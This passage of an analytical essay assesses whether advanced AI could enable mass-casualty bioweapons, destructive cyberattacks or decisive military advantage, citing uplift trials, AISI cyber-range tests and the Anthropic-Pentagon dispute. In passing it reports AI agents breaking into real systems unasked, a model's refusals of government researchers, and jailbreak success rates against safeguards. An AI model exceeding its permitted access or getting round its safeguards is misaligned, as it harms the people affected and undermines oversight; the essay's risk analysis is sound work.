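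Some commentators took the result as proof that manual skill keeps novices from making dangerous organisms. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked for another explanation in the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They focused on a stage that involved choosing the right pieces of DNA, which participants could do entirely on a computer.

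Of the 60 people in the AI group who reached this stage, Hong and colleagues had counted 56 as having requested the right materials. Only 12 people finished the task, about 21 per cent of the 56, which suggested that most had failed at the hands-on work. But the notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 had used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and four others the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on work may have been as high as 41 per cent. Those 29 might also have been the most capable participants, in which case the others would have done worse even with correct advice.

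Poor advice is a less durable barrier than clumsiness because a new model can remove it as soon as it is released. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models of 2026 no longer made several of the serious mistakes that had misled participants, and that they handled badly written questions much better than the older models did. Both findings suggest that a repeat of the trial would show more uplift, but they do not show how much more.

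#### What the trial leaves open

By early November 2026, nobody appeared to have published a comparable laboratory trial of that year's models. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Developers released four leading models during its eight weeks of laboratory work. METR proposes running trials every six months to check the quicker tests that companies use before each release.

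The trial also left out several of the six barriers. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials secretly, produce large quantities or deliver anything, so completing the tasks would not have proved that they could make a weapon. However, they were not allowed to study at home, whereas a determined attacker could practise for years.

The results also do not apply to experts. A trained biologist can spot bad advice and ask better questions, so AI might help experts more than beginners. In a test that Anthropic reported in 2026, biologists with doctorates wrote better plans with AI than with the internet alone, though assessors considered none of the plans fully workable. Nobody appears to have run a comparable trial with experts in a laboratory.

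Experts may also be the more dangerous group. The FBI concluded that a single scientist at an army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. He died before any trial, and some scientists dispute the finding. If the FBI was right, one insider managed to kill people with anthrax, which Aum had failed to do.

Even if AI greatly improved people's laboratory skills, the risk of an attack might rise by much less. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. This is only their opinion, but it makes sense if other barriers remain and few novices want to start an epidemic.

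Overall, AI has helped novices more with on-screen tasks than with laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, reaches a similar conclusion. It also cites evidence that current models can accurately guide a user through recreating a live human virus from synthetic DNA. Accurate guidance would remove one of the obstacles in the 2025 trial, but the user would still have to do the laboratory work.

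### The developers' own ratings

AI companies have been more worried about their models than the trial alone would justify. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biological and chemical capability, its first model to get that rating. OpenAI defines a "High" model as one that could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. It said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this and was applying the rating as a precaution.

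Anthropic has one threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and another for help with novel ones. In the system cards (technical reports) it published with new models in June and September 2026, it judged that its models had reached the first threshold but not the second. A novel pathogen could be more destructive than a known one if it spread more easily or evaded existing vaccines.

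Companies assign these ratings to their own models, and outsiders cannot repeat all of the tests behind them. A company might understate a danger to avoid delaying a product, or overstate it to advertise its model's capabilities. But companies can also test versions without safeguards, so they may know things that outside researchers do not. The ratings describe what those versions could do, while the public normally gets one that blocks dangerous requests.

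There is some evidence that AI can design new biological agents, though not ones that infect people. In August 2026, Stanford University and the Arc Institute said AI had composed complete, working genomes, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Sixteen of the designs became viruses that infected and killed *E. coli* bacteria. The article adds that relatively small, specialised models can do this work, which makes it harder to control by restricting the supply of advanced chips. Designing a virus that causes a pandemic would be much harder, since the virus would have to spread between people and overcome their immune systems. Fearon cites a 2025 review that found experts divided on whether this is feasible. He also thinks human genetic variation would make it difficult to target a pathogen at one population.

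### Raising the barriers

Fearon hopes that AGI would be as good at designing vaccines and antidotes as at designing pathogens. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but regulators did not authorise the first fully tested vaccines until December. Trials and manufacturing took up most of the time in between, and AI can only partly shorten them. Defenders also face the same slow laboratory work as attackers, and may then have to vaccinate billions of people.

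Good ventilation and well-fitting masks reduce the spread of almost any airborne disease, even before anyone has identified the pathogen. A nerve agent acts too quickly for a vaccine programme and stays near where it is released, so defence against it depends on detectors, antidotes and well-prepared hospitals.

Governments can also make materials harder to get. Companies that sell made-to-order DNA can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences and verify the customer's identity. New US rules for such orders drew "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts, according to a *Science* article listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Screening works whichever AI model the customer has used, but only at suppliers that take part, and a newly designed sequence may resemble nothing on the list.

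AI may help to close that gap. The start-up Radical Numerics claims that its model can recognise both natural and AI-engineered pathogens. The British government has put £100 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more. According to Hindustan Times, the lab will support research into medicines and vaccines, as well as work to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

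Researchers at RAND argue that no single safeguard is enough and recommend combining limits on access to AI, checks on the ingredients of weapons, detection of misuse, and plans for deterrence and response. MIT Technology Review reports that quite a few scientists think existing measures are adequate. The two views are easier to reconcile if the scientists are thinking of today's novices and RAND is planning for more capable AI and more skilled attackers.

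The right mix of defences also depends on the attacker. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes an analysis of nine layers of defence, in which cutting off information and materials might stop a lone attacker but would mostly fail against a state. A government can run its own laboratories, as the Soviet Union did, so other countries have to deter it instead.

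Fearon worries less about governments than about individuals, partly because governments fear retaliation. But retaliation requires knowing who carried out the attack, and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a US policy group, warns that AI could help to design biological agents that current methods can't trace to their source. A state that expected to remain anonymous would have less reason to fear retaliation.

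## How much damage could AI-run cyberattacks do?

There is more direct evidence about AI-run cyberattacks than about any other form of AI weapon. Malicious software is a finished weapon that costs almost nothing to copy, whereas a pathogen that exists only as a computer file cannot infect anyone. Cyberattacks are also easier to study, because researchers can safely let a model attack a network they have built and record how far it gets.

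### Tests on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model.

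In May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With so few attempts, the difference could be luck. But the newer version also completed 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower, a simulation that includes industrial equipment. No model had solved it before, and the earlier version of Mythos Preview had got stuck in the simulation's ordinary computer systems.

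Both simulations were easier to attack than a well-defended network. The models started with access to the network, faced few security tools and no human defenders, and were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could take over small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, but it could not say how the model would do against strong defences.

AISI also estimates the length of cyber task that models can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February it calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, almost a sixfold increase per year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, but their exact scores are very uncertain because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and both models completed nearly all of those.

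AISI then spent five months building a harder test, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would pass it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Zero Energy simulates a research company with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models took control in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

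Zero Energy still left out much of what makes a real attack difficult. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated security software, but no person or AI team responded to an intrusion. A setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on.

Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. A bank with a round-the-clock security team might therefore be much harder to attack than Zero Energy, and a hospital with old computers easier.

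### Real capabilities and real attacks

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why the company rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity on 1 September. A model qualifies for that rating if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws unaided, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only the goal. In expert-led tests, Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. This was OpenAI's own assessment, but AISI's later results are consistent with it.

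The public version has safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model still let through about one request in twelve, though OpenAI's separate monitoring may stop some of those. OpenAI also monitors Astra for unauthorised actions, since AI agents have sometimes broken into real systems without being asked.

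Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are harder to police because users can remove the safeguards. The most capable one AISI had tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber skills. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

AI also appears to help novices more with hacking than with laboratory work, because an agent can do the hacking itself but a novice biologist still has to handle the cells. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the AI of April 2026 made offensive cyber skills much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. An earlier RAND study had found no statistically significant uplift, and its participants almost never solved the harder challenges.

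The best-known real attack run largely by AI was a spying campaign. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations around the world. Anthropic estimated that AI agents did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Only a few break-ins succeeded, and Claude's reports sometimes included login details that did not work. China denied involvement.

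The campaign is evidence that AI can do much of the work of breaking into computer systems. It is weaker evidence about AI's ability to cause destruction, because the attackers wanted information. Spies can choose whichever of 30 targets turns out to be easy, whereas a saboteur may need to disable a particular power station on a particular day.

### NotPetya

NotPetya, a self-spreading program released in June 2017, is often called the most costly cyberattack in history. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military, but Russia denied responsibility. The attackers planted the program in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread to companies around the world. It looked like ransomware, which locks data until the victim pays, but paying offered no practical way to recover the files.

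It spread with the help of state-built tools, including EternalBlue, which the US National Security Agency had developed and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published in April 2017. Unlike a missile, which destroys itself on impact, a cyber weapon can survive for other people to copy. If an AI system built a powerful attack tool for one government, another attacker might later use it against that government's own citizens.

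Tom Bossert, then the US homeland security adviser, confirmed to *Wired* that a White House assessment put the total damage at about $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk estimated its losses at up to $300 million. It reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. The program also hit Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft.

NotPetya caused no known deaths. It destroyed data on office computers, but ships could still sail while staff took bookings by hand. It therefore did less harm in deaths per use than an artillery shell that kills one person, though it did more financial damage than many bombing raids.

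### Why cyberattacks have rarely decided wars

Cyberattacks played a fairly modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, although many experts had expected a sweeping cyber offensive. CNAS (2025), a US think tank, points out that sophisticated attacks require months of planning and thousands of hours of labour, which makes them hard to coordinate with a fast-moving war. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) adds that attackers have struggled to predict what their attacks will do and to work within complex secrecy rules. He expects AI to help attackers most by easing the shortage of cyber experts.

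Attackers also face what security scholars call the "subversive trilemma". An attacker who wants more speed, intensity or control usually has to accept less of the other two, according to *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026). NotPetya was fast and severe, but its makers could not confine it to Ukraine.

Cyber damage also tends to be temporary. Iran has more than 4,300 petrol stations, and an attack in 2021 disabled about 80 per cent of them. The stations had recovered by 2023, when another attack disabled about 70 per cent of them. Bahrami and colleagues attribute both attacks to Israel.

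They argue that AI could make temporary damage last by repeating attacks faster than the victim can recover. As an invented example, suppose engineers can restore 12 electricity substations a day. The engineers can keep up if attackers disable 10 a day, but if attackers disable 15, the number out of service grows by three a day and reaches 90 after a month.

But defenders also learn from each attack, and engineers can disconnect a repaired substation from outside networks before they switch it back on. Bahrami and colleagues concede that there is no complete public example of such an AI-enabled campaign. Bahrami works for Dreadnode, a company that builds offensive AI tools, so she has both expertise and a commercial interest in the subject.

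### Could a cyberattack kill as many people as bombing?

Cyberattacks have rarely been linked to deaths. In 2025 a London hospital trust said a 2024 ransomware attack on its blood-testing provider had contributed to a patient's death. To match the bombing of Tokyo, a cyberattack would have to kill at least 80,000 people. Unless it targeted nuclear command systems, it could do so only by disabling services that keep people alive or by causing physical disasters.

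Hurricane Maria gives a rough idea of how deadly losing those services can be. It struck Puerto Rico in September 2017 and wrecked the electricity grid, which took nearly a year to restore fully. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths over the next six months in a population of about 3.3 million. At that rate, 80,000 deaths would require similar conditions for about 90 million people. A blackout alone might kill fewer people, since the storm itself caused some of the deaths, although a blackout during a severe winter might kill more.

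Real attacks on power grids have been far smaller. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours by operating switches manually. For a blackout to last months, attackers would probably have to destroy equipment as well as data, because large transformers can take more than a year to replace. They would also have to overcome safety devices that work without computers, succeed at many differently designed sites, and stop governments from evacuating people or bringing in generators and water.

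A single industrial disaster might kill people more quickly. In 1984, a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. The leak, which was not caused by a cyberattack, happened beside a crowded district after several safety systems had failed or been out of service. Few sites are so dangerous and so poorly protected, and killing 80,000 people would probably take more than one such disaster.

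Cyberattacks can cause physical damage, though. In 2022 an attack on a steel plant in Khuzestan, Iran, spilled molten metal and started a fire. Bahrami and colleagues say the attackers used live camera footage to check that the floor was clear before they acted. A more ruthless group might have killed workers, but only those near the machinery.

AGI could provide the specialist labour needed to attack many sites at once, which is one of the main things attackers lack today. They would still need vulnerable equipment to target, and could rarely rehearse on an exact copy of a foreign power station. Large economic losses therefore seem much more likely than deaths on the scale of Tokyo. In wartime, cyberattacks might also kill indirectly, for instance by disabling air defences before a bombing raid.

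### A "splendid" first cyber strike

Mitre described to the Senate a "splendid" first cyber strike that would leave an enemy unable to hit back in cyberspace. He warned that this capability could upset the military balance in important regions and speed up the race for AI.

Disabling all of an enemy's means of cyber retaliation would be very difficult. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the enemy has 20 separate means and a strike has a 95 per cent chance of disabling each one. If the chances are independent, the strike has only a 36 per cent chance of disabling all 20 (0.95²⁰). A 99 per cent chance against each would raise this to 82 per cent.

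Success would be more likely if all 20 shared a flaw, because one attack could then disable them together. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists such "common mode failures" among the features of the internet. The enemy could lower the odds by keeping spare computers offline or having hackers work abroad. Even if the attack fully succeeded, the enemy would still have its missiles and aircraft.

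Richard Danzig thinks a smaller lead would still be valuable. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he calls the first mover's advantage "significant but perishable". A country that moves first can repair its own software before others attack it, and can plant hidden means of attack in an opponent's systems as a deterrent. Danzig argues that moving first is worthwhile whether attack or defence turns out to be stronger in the long run.

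The advantage disappears as rivals obtain similar AI and repair their systems. AISI's comparison suggests that the lead would last four to seven months against a rival that had to rely on the best open-weight model. A rival with its own advanced laboratory might catch up sooner. A government that took a year to adopt a new tool could lose its advantage before using the tool, so Danzig urges the Pentagon to act now. He is sceptical of the concept of AGI and expects AI to advance quickly at some tasks and slowly at others.

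Hidden cyber weapons are hard to use as deterrents because an opponent has to know about a weapon to be deterred by it, and can then remove it. Bahrami and colleagues reply that AI could keep finding new ways in, so the threat would come from its owner's proven skill rather than from one secret flaw. This would work only as long as attackers found openings faster than defenders closed them.

### Automated attack and automated defence

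AI that helps attackers find software flaws can also help the software's makers find them. In 2025 the US military research agency DARPA held the final of a competition for automated defence. The systems found 86 per cent of the artificial flaws in 54 million lines of code and fixed 68 per cent, according to Bahrami and colleagues. A year earlier, systems in the competition had found 37 per cent. Google's Big Sleep system found a real flaw that attackers were about to exploit, and a fix was ready within 48 hours.

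In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that the balance between attack and defence can change as both sides invest more. At first, more investment helps attackers, because the two sides tend to find different flaws. Eventually it helps defenders, because they find nearly all the flaws an attacker could use. They see a similar pattern in land warfare, where a small army leaves gaps along a border but a larger one can fill them.

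In a simple model, a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each have a probability *p* of finding any one of them. They search independently, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. On average, the attacker can then use 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*) flaws.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Average number of usable flaws | Chance that at least one is usable |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
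| 10% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

If AI raises *p* from 1 to 50 per cent, the attacker has 25 times as many flaws to use, even though both sides have improved equally. The program is safer than it was at the start only when *p* passes 99 per cent. Nobody knows the value of *p* for real software, but for much of it *p* is probably far below that level. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source projects, some of which automated tools had already tested extensively.

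Some of the model's assumptions favour defenders too much. Programmers keep adding new code with new flaws, and users do not install every fix. If only 90 per cent of the fixes reached a particular computer, an attacker with *p* at 99 per cent could use about 11 flaws instead of 1. But defenders can check their code before they release it, and they can still detect intruders who get in.

Installing fixes may be the slowest part of defence. Microsoft published a fix for the flaw behind EternalBlue in March 2017, three months before NotPetya used it to spread. According to the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by scientific advisers to the US government, AI is likely to favour attackers in the near term, partly because installing fixes often requires teams to coordinate and take care not to break other systems. The report says AI could favour defenders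 in the longer term if they invest enough.

Some researchers are more optimistic. Maschmeyer (2026), who formulated the subversive trilemma, argues that AI will probably help defenders more than attackers because it is good at detection but struggles with deception. Intruders have to avoid notice, and AISI's tests did not include a security team for the models to deceive. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* likewise predicts that attackers will have a brief opportunity before defenders gain the advantage. It notes that large organisations and security companies have the most data for training defensive AI.

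That advantage may not reach small hospitals, town councils and local water companies. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) examines such "trailing-edge" organisations, which are slow to adopt new defences. The balance could therefore favour defenders at a large bank but attackers at a local water company, and an attacker who wants to hurt civilians can choose the water company.

Restricting the most capable models gives defenders some time. OpenAI planned to extend access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities from a small group of testers to more people doing defensive work. If open-weight models remain four to seven months behind, defenders have about that long to find and fix flaws before anyone can download similar tools. Haigh advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours rather than days, but a power station may have to wait for its next planned shutdown.

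## Could armed forces with AGI overwhelm those without it?

A cyberattack needs little more than software and access to the target, but an army trying to take a city also needs vehicles, ammunition and fuel, which AGI could not replace. AGI might, however, speed up weapons research, control more drones than human pilots could, or run factories with hardly any workers. Strategists who expect AGI to give a decisive lead usually have all three in mind. Armed forces already use less capable AI, and their experience gives some idea of how fast they could adopt more advanced systems.

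### Military AI in 2026

On 9 January 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, issued three memoranda on AI, data and innovation. According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the aim is an "AI-first" fighting force, with seven priority projects, wider access to military data and more computing power. DefenseMirror's *U.S. War Department Launches Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy* reports that the plans include AI agents to help officers from planning a campaign through to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and hitting it. Defense One (2026) noted that the six-page strategy does not mention ethical use. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced that Elon Musk's chatbot Grok would be available on the department's networks, including classified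 ones.

The case for a decisive lead rests on general-purpose AI, which includes models such as Grok and Claude, because it might both design new weapons and plan supply routes. The targeting software that armed forces already use makes existing weapons more accurate but can do neither. Project Maven, which the US military began using in 2017, five years before ChatGPT appeared, picks out objects in drone video. Some Ukrainian drones can lock on to a vehicle the pilot has chosen and keep flying towards it after jamming cuts the radio link.

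American forces have reportedly used a general-purpose model in military operations. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, citing Al Jazeera, says they used Anthropic's Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon later used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war, according to a CNBC report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Such support could range from summarising documents to proposing targets. Neither report is evidence that the models changed the result.

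Evidence about China mostly concerns prototypes. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had adapted Llama, a free model from the American company Meta, to process intelligence and answer military questions. In 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled a military vehicle that runs on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A team at Xi'an Technological University claimed that its DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, though this speed is useful only if the scenarios resemble real battles.

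### The dispute over Claude

In February 2026 Anthropic refused a demand from Hegseth to let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance within the United States. On 3 March Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms with ties to foreign adversaries, and barred military contractors from using its products in their work for the department.

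He had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations. In August a Californian judge, Rita Lin, threw out one as "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The law in the Californian case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains.

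The appeals court therefore did not need to find that Anthropic meant any harm. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court reasoned partly that the model had refused requests from researchers at a government agency, and that the company had objected to a possible military operation as a breach of its terms of use. The Pentagon argued that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Anthropic had since resolved the earlier refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

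Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the judges to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to hear it. The same day, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said his department was not using Claude for "war activities" and complained that Anthropic would not allow its use for battlefield management or weapons development. Those restrictions would be much broader than the ban on fully autonomous weapons at the centre of the original dispute.

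A country can be home to the best AI in the world without its army being able to use it. The leading American models all belong to private firms, and the United States spent much of 2026 in a court dispute with one of them. The Pentagon can still buy from other companies, so losing one supplier does not leave it without advanced AI.

### Faster weapons research

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human level, could be militarily decisive. In "The Free World Must Prevail", part of *Situational Awareness*, he imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best humans, inventing weapons day and night.

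Aschenbrenner's main example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and its troops had plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition beat them in a 100-hour ground war. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He puts the coalition's lead in military technology at 20 to 30 years. If AI squeezed a century of military progress into a decade, a country could gain a lead that large in two or three years.

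This gives technology too much credit. The ground war came after more than five weeks of bombing, and many Iraqi units had built poor defences. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), the political scientist Stephen Biddle pointed out that US Marines with older tanks also won with very few losses. He concluded that the coalition's advanced weapons were so effective because Iraqi mistakes left their troops exposed. A more skilful army with the Iraqis' old equipment might have done much better.

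The claim about a century of progress has more behind it than an analogy. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, base it on a standard economic model of research:

Yearly growth of technology = constant × (research effort)^0.75 ÷ (level of technology)^2.4

The power of 0.75 accounts for duplicated work, since doubling the number of researchers does not double the number of discoveries. The power of 2.4 accounts for people tending to make the easy discoveries first. In this model, the steady growth rate of technology is 0.75 ÷ 2.4 times the growth rate of research effort. Effort has been growing by about 4 per cent a year, which gives technological progress of 1.25 per cent a year, enough to raise productivity about 3.5-fold in a century.

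To fit the same progress into ten years, technology would have to advance ten times as fast. Research effort would first have to rise about 21.5-fold, because 21.5^0.75 is 10. It would then have to grow by 40 per cent a year as discoveries became harder, a further 29-fold increase over the decade. Together, the two increases would multiply research effort by about 600.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect far more than that. In their conservative scenario, the total research effort of AI systems grows fivefold a year once it matches that of humans, making it about 10 million times larger after ten years. They think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, even if slow experiments and scarce equipment mean that it requires a 10,000-fold increase in research effort.

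Much depends on whether extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. Their model assumes that it can, up to a point. In a footnote they try a more pessimistic version, in which additional researchers soon run out of useful work to do in parallel, and concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade "no longer seems clear". Past data can't settle this, because research effort has never grown by anything like this much.

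Weapons may also benefit less than technology as a whole. MacAskill and Moorhouse average progress across all fields, so a boom in mathematics and computing could make up for slow progress in medicine. But a navy that needs a quieter submarine can't substitute progress in unrelated fields. The F-35 fighter took about 14 years to go from contract award in 2001 to its first operational squadron in 2015. Better simulations might have shortened this, but engineers have to fly an aircraft to find the simulations' errors. Small drones are much easier to test, and Ukrainian manufacturers often change their designs within weeks. AI researchers would probably improve such cheap weapons first.

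An entirely new weapon would matter more than a better fighter. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the invention and mass production of nuclear weapons increased the destructive power of the world's explosives ten-thousandfold between 1925 and the 1980s. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could invent weapons of mass destruction a thousand times more powerful than today's. Nuclear weapons are the only precedent for such a jump, and he doesn't propose a particular design.

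### Factories that build factories

Winning a long war depends on production as well as invention. American factories built about 96,000 aircraft in 1944, up from fewer than 6,000 in 1939, and neither Germany nor Japan could keep up. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that an automated economy could expand much further, because robots would mine the metal, build the factories and make more robots, so it would no longer run short of workers.

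In one of their examples, an automated factory can build a copy of itself in two years, and its owners devote three-quarters of its capacity to making copies. The number of factories then grows by 75 per cent every two years, or about 32 per cent a year. In another, a $100,000 robot replaces a worker paid $50,000 a year and does five times as much work, partly because it runs almost around the clock. After $25,000 in annual running costs, it earns $225,000 a year and pays for itself in less than six months. This assumes that the robot can do the whole job, but in 2025 they judged general-purpose robots to be about as dextrous as an extremely drunk person.

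Aschenbrenner likewise thinks growth could reach tens of per cent a year. The effect on the balance of power would build up gradually. If two countries started with equal economies, and one automated its industry and grew by 30 per cent a year while the other grew by 3 per cent, the first economy would be about twice the size of the second after three years and ten times its size after ten.

| Years after the start | Automated economy | Ordinary economy | Ratio |
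|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 1.09 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 1.16 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 13.8 | 1.34 | 10.3 |

If both countries spend the same share of their income on defence, the automated one has about ten times the military budget in the tenth year. Its total spending over the decade is only about 4.7 times as high, because most of the growth comes at the end. The weaker country could cut the final ratio of budgets to about two to one by raising its defence spending from 3 to 15 per cent of its income.

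The gap also reaches tenfold only if the weaker country goes ten years without copying the stronger one. If it automated its own industry after three years and then grew just as fast, the gap would stay at about two to one. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that growth might keep accelerating, in which case the ratio would rise every year even if the weaker country stayed just three years behind.

Growth of 30 per cent for a decade would be new for any large economy. The United States grew by 17 to 19 per cent a year between 1941 and 1943, but it could draw on idle factories and unemployed workers. Sustaining a faster rate for longer would depend on several assumptions:

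- Energy supply would have to grow almost as fast as output, unless industry became much more efficient. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that solar panels on less than 2 per cent of the world's oceans or deserts could supply 100 times as much energy as people use today.
- Those panels would need about 20 billion tonnes of copper, which is three times all known and estimated deposits. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that miners could turn to poorer ores and engineers could use less copper. But even a tenfold increase in energy would take about 2 billion tonnes, or nearly 90 years of mining at the 2024 rate.
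- Robots would have to do almost every job in the chain, including repairs. If people still had to do a tenth of the work, the supply of people would eventually limit growth again.
- Governments would have to allow the building. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect competition to take care of this, since a country that waived its planning rules could soon have most of the world's industry.
- Enemies would have to leave the factories, mines and shipping routes alone. A power station is hard to hide.

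Any of these could slow growth without stopping it. At 10 per cent a year, the automated economy would be just under twice as large as its rival after a decade. That would be a serious advantage in a long war, but many countries have fought richer enemies and held out.

### Are drone swarms weapons of mass destruction?

Automated factories could build huge numbers of small drones, and Aschenbrenner imagines billions of them. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Kallenborn, a consultant who specialises in unmanned weapons, argues that armed, fully autonomous drone swarms are weapons of mass destruction. He defines such a swarm as a group of armed drones that work together, moving and choosing targets without human help. He argues that it could pass any threshold for mass casualties and could not tell soldiers from civilians.

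Under the usual definition, a swarm that carries explosives is a conventional weapon, however many people it kills. If governments accepted Kallenborn's classification, existing treaties would apply to swarms, and other countries might have grounds to intervene against anyone who used one. This would be in addition to anything governments agree in the UN talks on autonomous weapons.

One person could launch as many autonomous drones as they could buy. Enough rifles could also kill 100,000 people, but every rifle needs somebody willing to fire it.

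Ukraine offers the best evidence of what cheap drones can do. A basic model, which a pilot steers by video, costs around $500, and the government says the country makes millions a year. In early 2025 the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. According to United Nations monitors, short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in Ukraine in 2025, more than twice as many as the year before. Those deaths are less than 1 per cent of the number killed in the bombing of Tokyo on a single night in 1945. But most of the pilots were aiming at soldiers, and the victims lived mainly near the front line, so the figure does not show how many people an attacker trying to massacre civilians could kill.

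Choussat (2026) reports that 75 per cent of some types of drone never reach their targets. If a quarter of $500 drones get through and each of those kills one person, killing 80,000 people would take roughly 320,000 drones and cost $160 million. Ukraine makes many more drones than that in a year.

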